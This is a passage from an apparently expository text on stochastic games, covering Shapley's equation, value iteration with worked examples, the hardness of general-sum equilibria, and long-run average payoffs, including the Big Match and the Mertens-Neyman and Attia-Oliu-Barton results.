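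(1 − γ) r(s, a, b) + γ · [sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a, b) f(s′)].

The stage game of s is the table of these numbers, with a row for each a and a column for each b. By von Neumann's theorem, this game has a value, written Φf(s). The Shapley operator Φ turns one list of estimates, f, into another, Φf, by computing this value for every state.

True values should survive this operation unchanged. If v(s′) is what player 1 can guarantee from each state tomorrow, the stage game built from v ought to be worth v(s) today, so

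v = Φv.

This is Shapley's equation. We must still show that it has exactly one solution and that the players can guarantee the values it gives in the long game, where they may use strategies far more complicated than a random choice of action at a single stage.

Renault's example from the first section has one live state. Every cell except (T, L) fixes the payoff for ever, at 1 or at 0, so those cells are worth 1 or 0 whatever γ is. After (T, L), player 1 gets nothing now and faces the same state again. If f is the estimate for the live state, its stage game is

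| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | γf | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 |

Playing T with probability x earns 1 − (1 − γf)x against L and x against R. For f between 0 and 1, these are equal at x = 1/(2 − γf), and the payoff is then also 1/(2 − γf). Shapley's equation is therefore

v = 1/(2 − γv), or γv² − 2v + 1 = 0,

and its solution is v = 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), as Renault finds. At γ = 3/4 the value is 2/3. The optimal probability of T is always the same number as the value here, so player 1 should play T two times out of three. By symmetry, player 2 should play L two times out of three.

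The quadratic's other root is 2 when γ = 3/4. No strategy can earn 2 in a game whose payoffs are 0 and 1. The root also fails to solve Shapley's equation, because with f = 2 the top left entry would be 1.5, player 1 would always play T, player 2 would answer with R, and the stage game would be worth 1 rather than 2.

### Why the equation has exactly one solution

The proof uses the fact that if no entry of a matrix game changes by more than d, the game's value changes by at most d. Let x be player 1's optimal mixture in a game A, and let B be the changed game. By playing x, player 1 earns at most d less against each column in B than in A, so val B is at least val A − d. Swapping A and B shows that val B is at most val A + d. *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games* (Federgruen, 1980) proves both bounds in one line of inequalities by pairing each player's optimal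 mixture in one game with the opponent's in the other.

Now take two lists of estimates, f and g, that differ by at most d in any state. Their stage games contain the same payoffs for today. The expected worth of tomorrow's state differs by at most d, because it is an average of numbers that each differ by at most d, and it enters the table with weight γ. The entries therefore differ by at most γd, and so do the values. With ‖f − g‖ for the largest difference over all states,

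‖Φf − Φg‖ ≤ γ‖f − g‖.

A contraction is a rule that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1. In the example, with γ = 3/4, the estimates 0 and 1 become 0.5 and 0.8, so the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.3, below the limit of 0.75. In Shapley's original set-up, where the game has a chance of stopping at every stage, Kalogiannis gets the same inequality with 1 minus the smallest stopping probability in place of γ.

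Φ therefore has at most one fixed point. If Φf = f and Φg = g, the distance between f and g is at most γ times itself, so it is zero because γ < 1.

To see that a solution exists, start from any list f₀ and apply Φ again and again to get f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Each change is at most γ times the one before. If the latest change was c, all the later changes together therefore come to at most

γc + γ²c + γ³c + … = γc/(1 − γ).

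The lists must settle down to some limit w, and Φw = w.

In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin derives the contraction from two simpler properties. Raising any of the estimates never lowers the value of a stage game, and raising all of them by the same constant t raises that value by exactly γt. Both properties are useful again later for bounding the value from above and below.

### Why the players can enforce it

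So far w is only the solution of an equation. Let player 1 use a stationary strategy that plays, in each state s, an optimal mixture for the stage game built from w. Player 2 may use any strategy, including one that depends on the whole history.

After the history hₜ, player 2 chooses some column or some mixture of columns. Player 1's mixture guarantees the value of the stage game against all of them, and that value is w(sₜ). So whatever the history and whatever player 2 has made of it,

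E[(1 − γ)rₜ + γw(sₜ₊₁) | hₜ] ≥ w(sₜ).

Multiply this by γᵗ⁻¹, take expected values and add up the first n stages. The term in w(s₂) on the left at stage 1 cancels the one on the right at stage 2, and so on down the line, which leaves

E[(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ)] ≥ w(s₁) − γⁿE[w(sₙ₊₁)].

As n grows, the last term goes to zero and the left side becomes the discounted payoff. Player 1 therefore guarantees a payoff of at least w(s₁). The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that player 2 can keep player 1's payoff to at most w(s₁), so w is the value.

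Shapley reached the same conclusion by changing the rules slightly, as Kalogiannis recounts. In the modified game, play stops after n stages and player 1 receives a bonus equal to the value w assigns to the next state. With this bonus, the stationary strategies secure exactly w. Removing the bonus and letting play continue changes the total by an amount that goes to zero as n increases.

Player 1 can compute the strategy from the rules and γ, and can play it by observing only the current state, without remembering earlier actions. The guarantee holds even if player 2 knows the strategy in advance. In the example with γ = 3/4, playing T with probability 2/3 earns exactly 2/3 whether player 2 always plays L, always plays R, or follows any plan for switching between them.

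Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, states the theorem as a minimax theorem in which the value is the same whether both players choose from all strategies, only Markov strategies, or only stationary strategies. Restricting a player to stationary strategies therefore does not reduce the value that player can guarantee, even against an opponent who remembers the full history of play.

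Small mistakes can add up over the stages, however. Sorin shows that if a player's mixture falls short of the optimum by at most ε in every stage game, the stationary strategy falls short by at most ε/(1 − γ) in the whole game. For example, if player 1 plays T with probability 0.9 instead of 2/3, this guarantees 0.55 in the stage game built from the true value, a shortfall of about 0.117. But if player 2 always plays L, player 1 repeats the mistake at every stage while the game stays open and gets only 0.308 overall. The loss is 0.359, about three times the single-stage shortfall but below Sorin's limit of 0.467.

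### Value iteration step by step

The existence proof is already an algorithm. Someone who knows the rules and wants the value to within ε can proceed as follows.

1. Choose any starting estimates f₀(s), for example 0.
2. For each state s, fill in the stage game from the current estimates. Write m(a, b) for its entries.
3. Solve each stage game by the linear program of the previous section: choose the mixture x that maximises z, subject to Σ x(a)m(a, b) ≥ z for every column b, where the sum runs over the rows a.
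4. Replace each estimate by the z found for that state.
5. Stop if γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any state is at most ε. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In a Markov decision process, step 3 would only mean picking the largest of a few numbers, so *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2013) treats the linear program as a generalisation of taking a maximum. Each program is small because its size depends on the number of actions in one state, not on the number of states. Federgruen contrasts this with methods, including an early form of policy iteration, that in every round solve a system of at least as many equations as there are states.

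In the example, the two absorbing states are worth 1 and 0, so only the live state needs estimating. With γ = 3/4 and an initial estimate of 0, the first stage game has 0 in the top left corner and is worth 0.5. In the second round that corner becomes 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the linear program is to maximise z subject to 0.375x₁ + x₂ ≥ z, x₁ ≥ z and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The solution is x₁ = z = 0.615. Each later round repeats this calculation with the latest estimate.

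| Round | Estimate | Last change | Error bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 1.5000 | 0.1667 |
| 2 | 0.6154 | 0.1154 | 0.3462 | 0.0513 |
| 3 | 0.6500 | 0.0346 | 0.1038 | 0.0167 |
| 4 | 0.6612 | 0.0112 | 0.0335 | 0.0055 |
| 5 | 0.6648 | 0.0037 | 0.0110 | 0.0018 |

The error bound is γc/(1 − γ), the sum from the existence proof. At γ = 3/4, this is three times the last change. The bound is still slightly above 0.01 after the fifth round, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes six rounds.

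In the table, each round reduces the error to about a third of what it was, while the contraction argument guarantees only a reduction to three quarters. The error falls faster because the future matters only if the players choose (T, L), which happens with probability 4/9 under optimal play, and three quarters of 4/9 is 1/3. Convergence doesn't speed up in this way in a game where play never reaches an absorbing state.

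Poor initial estimates slow value iteration down but don't change the values it converges to. If the absorbing state with payoff 1 also starts with an estimate of 0, the live state's first two estimates are 0.125 and 0.245, and the algorithm has to compute the values of both states together.

The largest and smallest changes together give tighter bounds. Van der Wal's *The method of successive approximations for the discounted Markov game* presents several algorithms of this kind, each of which gives an upper and a lower bound on the value. One such pair of bounds follows from Sorin's two properties. If every state's estimate rose by between m and M in the last round, the next round will raise it by between γm and γM, and so on. The value of each state therefore lies between γm/(1 − γ) and γM/(1 − γ) above its latest estimate. After five rounds of the example, m is 0, because the absorbing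 states do not change, and M is 0.0037, so the value must lie between 0.6648 and 0.6759. If all the estimates had risen by the same amount, the two bounds would coincide and the algorithm could stop with the exact value.

After k rounds, the estimate fₖ(s) is the value of the game that starts in state s and ends after k stages, with f₀ of the final state as a last payoff. The same recursion works for games scored by the average of n stages, but with different weights. With n stages left, the present stage has weight 1/n and the future has weight (n − 1)/n, which plays the role of γ and falls to 0 at the last stage. The example's value per stage is 1/2 over one stage, 4/7 over two and, by Renault's recursion, 21/34 over three.

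### Reading off a strategy

The linear programs produce mixtures as well as values. When the algorithm stops, player 1 can play the mixture x found for each state in the last round whenever the game is in that state. Player 2's mixtures come from the dual programs.

To see how good player 1's strategy is, fix x and let only player 2 optimise. Replace the Shapley operator by a rule Φₓ that gives each state the worst payoff x can produce in its stage game. This is again a contraction with factor γ, and its fixed point is what x really guarantees. On the last round's stage games Φₓ and Φ agree, since x was optimal there. The same geometric sum then places both the true value and the true guarantee within γc/(1 − γ) of the final estimate, where c is the last change. They can differ from each other by at most twice that:

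loss ≤ 2γc/(1 − γ).

Lagoudakis and Parr prove the bound without the γ in the numerator, then note that it can be tightened by that factor. They add that no better bound holds in general, since it is already tight for one-player games. They doubt its practical use for very large games, where the estimates come from an approximation, such as a weighted sum of a few state features, and nobody can check every state to find the largest change.

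After five rounds of the example, player 1 would play T with probability 0.6648. Against this stationary strategy, player 2 faces a Markov decision process and needs to consider only pure stationary replies. Player 1 earns 0.6648 if player 2 always plays R and 0.6685 if player 2 always plays L. The strategy therefore guarantees 0.6648, a loss of less than 0.002, while the formula allows a loss of up to 0.022. Player 2's mixture from the same round holds player 1 to 0.6685, so the value lies between 0.6648 and 0.6685. Anyone can check these bounds without knowing how the strategies were found.

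The term "equilibrium" can still be used for these guarantees. Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, promise an "ε-Nash equilibrium", which they define as a pair of strategies that each guarantee the value to within ε. In zero-sum terms, these are ε-optimal strategies. This definition is slightly stronger than requiring that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, which ensures only that each strategy guarantees the value to within 2ε.

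Feng and Guo also extend Shapley's method to a game in which either player may end play at any stage. Player 1 receives g₁(s) if player 1 stops, or if both stop together, and g₂(s) if only player 2 stops. The new operator takes the value of the usual stage game, lowers it to g₂(s) if it is higher, and then raises the result to g₁(s) if it is lower. Applying the same limits to two numbers never moves them further apart, so the operator is still a contraction. The discount factor may vary with the state, provided that it stays below some number ᾱ less than 1. For example, a firm's discount factor may vary with its cash reserves because its financing costs depend on them.

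Feng and Guo even allow payoffs to grow without limit, for example with the length of a queue. An error of 10 matters less in a state where the stakes are in the thousands, so they measure errors relative to a function that grows with the stakes. If the expected size of this function grows by a factor of at most m per stage, the operator contracts by a factor of ᾱm, which must be less than 1, so discounting has to outpace growth. With finitely many states and actions, linear programs again give the strategies, including the states in which each player should stop, and the error bound has the same form as in the table above.

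### A value that no finite calculation reaches

If the entries of a matrix game are rational numbers, so is its value, because linear programs with rational data have rational solutions. Shapley's games do not behave so well. At γ = 1/2, the example has the value

1/(1 + √(1/2)) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.5858,

although every payoff, every transition probability and the discount factor are rational. Value iteration from 0 produces 1/2, 4/7, 7/12, 24/41 and 41/70. The estimates are already correct to nearly four decimal places, but all of them are fractions, and none will ever equal 2 − √2.

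Federgruen concludes, based on work by Bewley and Kohlberg, that no algorithm limited to a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can find the exact value of every such game. An algorithm must either approximate the value or give it in another form, such as a polynomial equation and an interval that contains the right root.

This requires two players. In a Markov decision process, some pure stationary strategy is optimal, and once that strategy is known, the values solve a system of linear equations. In the example, the unknown probability of T multiplies the unknown value of the live state, which makes the equation quadratic.

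As γ rises and the players become more patient, a stage spent on (T, L) reduces player 1's payoff less, so player 1 plays T more often, with probability 1/2 at γ = 0 and 10/11 at γ = 0.99. The value of the game also rises with γ and tends to 1 as γ tends to 1, a limit that becomes important for long-run averages.

### Why the recursion fails when interests are not opposed

Replacing the value of each stage game with a Nash equilibrium does not give a well-defined method for general-sum stochastic games, because a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. The two friends' game in the previous section had three, worth 2, 1 and 2/3 to the row player. Suppose the row player first decides alone whether to stay at home, which gives each friend 3/2, or to go out and play the theatre-or-football game the next day. Ignoring discounting, going out is right if both friends will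 end up at the theatre and wrong in the other two cases. The rules don't determine which equilibrium's payoffs to enter in today's payoff table.

Farina describes how to find an equilibrium of a game with a fixed last stage: start at the end, pick any equilibrium of each stage game, pass its payoffs back one stage, and repeat. Different choices might lead to an equilibrium of the whole game with quite different payoffs. This procedure has no starting point in a game without a last stage, and repeating the step from an arbitrary guess of the payoffs may not converge.

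There is another obstacle besides multiple equilibria. Suppose only the column player has a choice, between a and b. In each pair of payoffs, the row player's comes first.

| a | b |
|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 1, δ |

If δ is slightly below 0, the column player chooses a and the row player gets 3. If δ is slightly above 0, the column player chooses b and the row player gets 1. Each case has only one equilibrium, yet a tiny change in one entry moves the row player's payoff by 2. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because two columns that give the column player nearly the same payoff also give the row player nearly the same payoff. The contraction proof depended on small changes in the entries causing only small changes in the value, so it has no general-sum counterpart.

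At δ = 0 the column player is indifferent and may mix in any proportion, so the row player may get anything from 1 to 3. A stationary equilibrium may need one particular mixture to keep the row player's incentives right in some other state, but the column player's own payoffs don't determine which one. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a result of Zinkevich and others that no method in the value iteration family can find stationary equilibria in every general-sum stochastic game.

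Fink and Takahashi proved independently in 1964 that every finite discounted game, with any number of players, has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. As Sorin explains, Shapley looked for a fixed point among payoffs, using a rule that brings any two payoff estimates closer together, while the general-sum proof looks for a fixed point among strategies. Given a stationary strategy for each player, one computes the resulting payoffs, builds the stage games from them, and finds each player's best replies in those games. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some combination of strategies is among its own best replies. The theorem gives no method for finding such a combination, and repeatedly replacing strategies with best replies may cycle.

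### How hard stationary equilibria are to find

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum stochastic game is at least as hard as finding one of a one-stage game, because a one-stage game is a stochastic game with one state and γ = 0. The one-stage problem is already PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but for which computer scientists expect no algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time. Deng and colleagues proved that adding states and discounting does not push the problem into a harder class. Finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as the hardest problems in PPAD and no harder.

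In a one-stage game, a mediator can draw a pair of actions from a joint lottery that both players know, and tell each player which action to take. The lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would gain by deciding, before hearing the recommendation, to ignore it and do something else. A linear program finds such a lottery quickly, even when Nash equilibria are too hard to compute. One could try the same approach in a stochastic game, with one lottery for each state.

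Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that finding a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium of a general-sum stochastic game is also PPAD-hard. The problem is hard even when two players take turns, the discount factor is 1/2, and the strategies need only be within some fixed constant of equilibrium from every state. Because only one player acts in each state of such a game, a mediator has nothing to coordinate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

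In the proof, every state has two actions, so a stationary strategy assigns each state one number, the probability of the second action. Small groups of states act as the gates of a circuit. The payoffs ensure that, in any near-equilibrium, the number at a gate's output is roughly the right function of the numbers at its inputs. Finding such an equilibrium therefore gives consistent values for the whole circuit, and finding those values is a known PPAD-complete problem. The construction is simplest with a separate player for every state. To use only two players, Daskalakis and colleagues first rearrange the circuit so that the rewards one player needs for different gates never conflict.

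The zero-sum version of these games is easy by comparison. When players take turns, each stage game reduces to picking the largest or smallest of a few numbers, and neither player has to randomise. At γ = 1/2, every round of value iteration at least halves the error, so ten rounds cut it by a factor of about a thousand. The difficulty of the general-sum problem therefore cannot come from simultaneous moves, distant horizons or demands for great precision. The hardness results are worst-case, though, and the games in the proof are built to be difficult.

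The evidence for hardness is a little weaker if a strategy has to be good only on average over a given starting distribution. Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness when the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the number of states. For a constant error, they rely on the unproved "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still lists that case as conditional.

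Their proof also left open whether mediators could help in games where the players do not take turns controlling the transitions. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) rules out one promising case, showing that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if a single player controls all the transitions and each player has only two actions. Here the hardness does not come from coarse correlated equilibria reducing to Nash equilibria.

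Letting strategies depend on the date makes the problem much easier. At γ = 1/2, everything after the seventh stage carries less than 1% of the total weight, so the players can plan seven stages by backward induction and do anything afterwards. Daskalakis and colleagues note that this yields approximate coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time, and in turn-based games these are also approximate Nash equilibria. So in a general-sum game, finding an equilibrium whose strategies ignore the date can be hard even when finding a date-dependent one is easy. In a zero-sum game, the players lose nothing by ignoring the date, because the same mixtures solve Shapley's equation at every stage.

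## From 1957: long-run average payoffs, where a value can exist without an equilibrium

In 1957 Gillette began to study stochastic games without a discount factor, in which the players care only about the long-run average of the payoffs. Shapley's proof does not work for these games. Mathematicians took more than twenty years to prove that they always have a value, even though some have no Nash equilibrium.

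### What the discount did in Shapley's proof

With γ = 1, the contraction inequality of the previous section becomes ‖Φf − Φg‖ ≤ ‖f − g‖, so applying Φ never moves two lists of estimates further apart but may not bring them closer. For example, if every estimate in one list is 1 higher than in the other, every stage game is worth exactly 1 more, and the distance between the lists stays at 1 however many times Φ is applied.

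Today's payoff had weight 1 − γ, which is now 0. Shapley's equation v = Φv therefore requires only that each state's value equal the value the players can expect tomorrow's state to have. Any list that gives all states the same value satisfies it, whatever the payoffs are.

The argument that player 1 can enforce the solution also fails, because it relied on the discounted worth of the state after n stages, γⁿE[w(sₙ₊₁)], going to zero. Without discounting, this term does not shrink. A player can follow the recipe at every stage, always have expected future payoffs worth w according to the solution, and never receive any of them.

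### The Big Match

Gillette's example of the difficulty, the Big Match, has one open state and two absorbing ones:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 now and for ever | 0 now and for ever |
| **B** | 0, and play again | 1, and play again |

*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* describes it as a guessing game. Player 1 tries to predict player 2's action and earns a point for each correct prediction. Playing B means predicting R, and the game continues whether or not the prediction is right. Playing T means predicting L, and this prediction is final, so player 1 gets 1 forever if it is right and 0 forever if it is wrong.

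Every discounted version has value 1/2. If we estimate the open state's value as 1/2, the stage game has the rows (1, 0) and (γ/2, 1 − γ/2). Player 2 holds both rows to 1/2 by playing L and R with equal probability. Player 1 gets 1/2 against both columns by playing T with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 at γ = 0.9 and 1/101 at γ = 0.99. The n-stage versions also have value 1/2, and with n stages left, player 1 should play T with probability 1/(n + 1).

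As the players become more patient, the optimal probability of T tends to 0. But if player 1 never plays T, player 2 can always play L, and player 1 gets nothing. Against any other stationary strategy, player 2 can always play R. For example, if player 1 plays T once in a thousand stages on average, player 1 gets 1 per stage for about a thousand stages and 0 for ever after. The long-run average is 0 in both cases, so no stationary strategy guarantees more than 0.

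Player 1 does no better with a probability of T that depends only on the stage number. The chance that the first T comes after stage N tends to 0 as N grows, so player 2 can choose an N for which it is below 1%. Player 2 then plays R up to stage N and L from then on. If player 1 plays T by stage N, the payoff is 0 forever after, and if player 1 never plays T, every payoff after stage N is 0. Player 1 therefore gets a positive long-run average only if the first T comes after stage N, which happens less than 1% of the time.

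Player 2 can simply toss a fair coin between L and R, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of exactly 1/2 at every stage, whatever player 1 does (Neyman 2026, *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*).

### A strategy that reacts to the opponent's record

Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can guarantee almost 1/2 by watching what player 2 has done. Renault presents their strategy with a counter m, the number of times player 2 has played R minus the number of times player 2 has played L. Player 1 first chooses a whole number M and then, while the game is open, plays T with probability

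1/(m + M + 1)².

For M = 4, the probabilities are:

| R's minus L's so far | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of T** | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/16 | 1/25 | 1/36 | 1/49 |

When player 2 has mostly played R, player 1 has been earning points and has little reason to risk a final prediction. When player 2 has mostly played L, player 1 has earned little, but player 2 has risked T ending the game at 1. Player 1 then plays T more often.

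Over n stages, this strategy guarantees an expected average payoff of at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n).

For the proof, score an open game as 1/2 and a finished one as 1 or 0. The first claim is that this score, after any number of stages, is on average at least M/(2(M + 1)). Before the first stage it is 1/2, which is enough. For later stages the proof goes by induction. If player 2 starts with L, then player 1 wins at once with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise continues as if the starting number had been M − 1. If player 2 starts with R, player 1 loses at once with the same probability, and otherwise continues with M + 1. For M = 4, the two cases give

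- after L: 1/25 + (24/25)(3/8) = 0.4
- after R: (24/25)(5/12) = 0.4.

Both equal M/(2(M + 1)) for every M. The squares in the formula for T make them equal, so neither of player 2's choices is better than the other.

The second step compares the score with real payoffs. While the game is open, player 1 earns a point for each R. The counter cannot fall below −M, because player 1 plays T for certain when it reaches −M. In k open stages, player 2 must therefore have played R at least (k − M)/2 times, so player 1's real total is at most M/2 below the k/2 counted in the score. Averaged over n stages, this shortfall is at most M/(2n) per stage.

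With M = 4, player 1 does much better than the guaranteed 0.4 against an opponent who always plays the same action. If player 2 always plays L, the game ends at 1 within five stages. If player 2 always plays R, there is a 4/5 probability that player 1 never plays T, so player 1's expected long-run average is 0.8. Player 1 gets exactly 0.4 if player 2 alternates L and R, because each pair of stages then ends the game at 1 with probability 0.04 and at 0 with probability 0.06.

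A larger M brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2, but the strategy needs more stages to approach that guarantee. With M = 49, the guarantee is 0.49 in the long run and more than 0.487 over 10,000 stages. Over the same number of stages, the optimal strategy for γ = 0.99 would average about 0.01 against an opponent who always plays R.

### No optimal strategy, and so no equilibrium

The Big Match therefore has value 1/2 under the long-run average. Player 2's coin-tossing strategy is optimal. Player 1 has an ε-optimal strategy for every ε > 0 but no optimal strategy.

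Suppose that some strategy guaranteed exactly 1/2, and that after some history that can occur against the fair coin it played T with probability p > 0. Player 2 could play R after that history and toss the coin at every other stage. If play reaches this history, player 1 gets 0 with probability p and can otherwise expect 1/2, so the expected payoff is (1 − p)/2. In all other cases player 1 gets at most 1/2, so the overall payoff is below 1/2, which contradicts the guarantee. The strategy therefore never plays T after any history that can occur against the coin. Since the coin can produce every sequence of L's and R's, the strategy never plays T against constant L either. It then earns 0, so no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2.

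The Big Match has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players may randomise and remember everything, because an equilibrium of a zero-sum game consists of two optimal strategies and one player has none. The game still has a value, because the definition only requires that each player can guarantee a payoff arbitrarily close to it.

The game does have approximate equilibria. If player 1 uses M = 49 and player 2 tosses the coin, player 1 cannot gain by switching and player 2 can gain at most 0.01. But in a zero-sum game an approximate equilibrium is just a pair of nearly optimal strategies, so it adds nothing to the minimax solution. Every finite or discounted version of the game has an exact equilibrium, but player 1's strategy in it depends on n or γ, so a player who knows only that the game will be long cannot use it. The limit of that strategy is never to play T, which is worthless.

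### Hide-or-Run

Also in 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett studied what he called recursive games, in which the players receive nothing until play reaches an absorbing state. Renault's example from the first section, in which play continues only after (T, L), is a recursive game.

Computer scientists call the same structure Hide-or-Run. Player 1 is hiding and wants to get home without being hit by player 2, who has only one snowball. Player 1 can hide (T) or run (B), and player 2 can wait (L) or throw (R). Player 1 gets home by running while player 2 waits, or after player 2 throws the snowball while player 1 is hiding. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* cites it as a finite game in which the player who wants to reach a target has no optimal strategy.

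If player 1 runs with probability ε at every stage, the game eventually ends. Player 1 wins with probability 1 − ε if player 2 throws, and always wins by running while player 2 waits. This stationary strategy therefore guarantees 1 − ε, and because ε can be arbitrarily small, the value is 1. No strategy guarantees exactly 1. If player 1 might run at some stage, player 2 can wait until then and throw. If player 1 never runs, player 2 can keep waiting, and player 1 never wins.

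At γ = 1, Shapley's equation for this game is v = 1/(2 − v), whose only solution is v = 1. This is the right value, but the strategy the equation yields is to hide forever, which guarantees only 0. In the Big Match, the equation does not determine the value, because the stage game has rows (1, 0) and (v, v) and is worth v for every v between 0 and 1, so every such v is a solution.

Everett proved that recursive games have a value and that stationary strategies suffice to get within ε of it. In the Big Match, getting within ε of the value also requires memory. Both examples depend on the players choosing simultaneously. In finite turn-based games with a target to reach, both players have optimal strategies that are stationary and pure.

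### The limit of the discounted values

The discounted value of the Big Match is 1/2 for every γ, and that of Hide-or-Run is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which rises to 1 as γ tends to 1. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the discounted values of every finite stochastic game converge as γ tends to 1. As n grows, the values of the n-stage games converge to the same limit.

With one player, each fixed pure stationary strategy earns a discounted payoff that is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. There are finitely many such strategies, and two different ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of γ, so one strategy is best for all γ above some threshold below 1. Blackwell proved this in 1962.

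With two players, the optimal mixtures may keep changing with γ, as they do in the Big Match. But finitely many polynomial inequalities in γ, the mixtures and the values say that the mixtures are optimal. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, the mixtures can be eliminated, leaving polynomial conditions on γ and the values alone. A function described in this way cannot oscillate for ever as γ approaches 1. Bewley and Kohlberg concluded that near γ = 1 each state's value is a power series in some fractional power of 1 − γ. For Hide-or-Run, the series is

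1 − √(1 − γ) + (1 − γ) − …

The n-stage values approach the discounted values because the first of n stages has weight 1/n, as does the first stage of a discounted game with γ = 1 − 1/n. For n = 3, Hide-or-Run is worth 0.618 per stage, compared with 0.634 in the corresponding discounted game. Renault shows that this gap vanishes as n grows, because the series limits the total change in the discounted values.

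### One strategy for every long game

The limit approximates the value of a long game when the players know its length. A uniform value, as defined in the first section, requires a single strategy that does well in all long games. Kohlberg proved in 1974 that games with a single non-absorbing state have a uniform value, and Mertens and Neyman proved it for all finite stochastic games in 1981. Their strategies are also ε-optimal in the endless game. Monash had independently announced a weaker result, in which the number of stages needed could depend on the opponent's strategy.

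Call 1 − γ a player's impatience. At each stage, player 1 plays an optimal strategy for the discounted game with the current impatience, which varies with a running credit. In the version that Renault gives, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the credit changes after each stage by

payoff received − current discounted value of the new state + 4ε,

except that it never drops below its starting level. The higher the credit, the lower the impatience. In the Big Match, a run of R's builds up credit and makes T rarer, while a run of L's does the opposite, much as in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy.

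The proof has to show that player 1 neither ruins the future for the sake of payoffs now nor waits for ever.

1. Optimal play in the current discounted game means that today's payoff and tomorrow's value, properly weighted, are on average worth at least today's value.
2. The impatience changes slowly, and Bewley and Kohlberg's series ensures that the discounted values then change very little.
3. The rule for the credit turns these facts into a lower bound: the expected value of the current state never falls much below its initial level.
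4. If payoffs lagged behind these values for long, the credit would sink to its minimum. Impatience is highest there, and the proof shows that the expected number of such stages is bounded, however long the game lasts. Average payoffs therefore keep up with the values, apart from a small error.

This strategy uses more information than Shapley's, which depends only on the current state. Attia and Oliu-Barton point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that, for long-run averages, the existence of the value relies on the players observing the stage payoffs.

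### Other ways to score an endless game

Martin proved a much more general theorem in 1998. In the form that Sudderth states for stochastic games, a game has a value if it has at most countably many states, each player has finitely many actions, and the payoff is a bounded Borel function of the entire play. Borel functions include practically any function one can define explicitly, such as the lim inf or lim sup of the average payoff, or whether play visits some state infinitely often.

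The theorem is more general than Mertens and Neyman's but gives less information about each game. It treats one payoff rule at a time, so it does not provide a strategy that works for all long horizons or connect the value to discounted games. It can also fail without the restriction on actions. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, neither can guarantee anything, because a large enough number will almost certainly beat any lottery over numbers.

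Neyman's 2026 paper finds a different kind of limit. It considers rules that assign weights to sets of stages, where the total weight is 1 and a set's weight stays the same when all its stages move one later. Such a rule can extend the ordinary long-run average, or it can extend averages over longer and longer blocks of stages that start very late and make up a vanishing share of the game.

Under some of these rules, the Big Match has no value. Suppose player 2 draws a random sequence in which each action is L with a small probability p. If player 1 plays T, player 2 plays L at that stage with probability p, so the chance that the game ends with payoff 1 is at most p. The sequence almost surely contains runs of L of every length, and a rule based only on those runs gives a score of 0 if player 1 never plays T. Player 1 therefore gets at most p. The rule in this argument is chosen after player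 1's strategy is known, but Neyman also constructs a rule, fixed in advance, under which player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0.

Player 2 still cannot guarantee holding player 1's payoff below 1/2. If player 1 knows player 2's strategy, player 1 can play B until the first stage at which L has a probability above 1/2, and then play T. The expected payoff is then at least 1/2 at every stage. This is consistent with Mertens and Neyman, whose guarantee covers averages that start at the first stage.

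### A formula for the value

Mertens and Neyman had proved that the value exists, but there was no tractable formula for it until Attia and Oliu-Barton published one in 2019. They fix a starting state and turn the stochastic game into a single matrix game, with a row for each pure stationary strategy of player 1 and a column for each of player 2. For each pair of these strategies, the discounted payoff is a ratio of two determinants, N/D, with D positive. Given any number z, the matrix entry for that pair is N − zD. The value of this matrix game falls as z rises, and it is 0 exactly when z is the discounted value of the stochastic game.

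The long-run value can be found from F(z), the limit of the matrix game's value divided by (1 − γ)^n as γ tends to 1, where n is the number of states. F(z) may be infinite, but it is positive when z is below the long-run value and negative when z is above it.

In the Big Match, after removing duplicate rows and columns and a common factor, the matrix is

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 − z | −z |
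| **B** | −(1 − γ)z | (1 − γ)(1 − z) |

For z between 0 and 1, its value is (1 − γ)(1 − 2z)/(2 − γ). Dividing by the remaining factor 1 − γ and letting γ tend to 1 gives F(z) = 1 − 2z, which changes sign at z = 1/2. For Hide-or-Run, F is infinite for every z below 1 and equals −1 at z = 1.

One can therefore find the value by bisection on z, using the sign of F to choose which half of the interval to keep. To compute the sign, one replaces the limit with a γ close enough to 1 and solves a linear program. But the matrix soon becomes too large. With two actions per state, it has 1,024 rows for ten states and more than a billion for thirty. The formula also relies on finite action sets. Vigeral found a game with infinitely many actions whose discounted values do not converge, even though its payoffs and transitions are continuous.

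### How much a player has to remember

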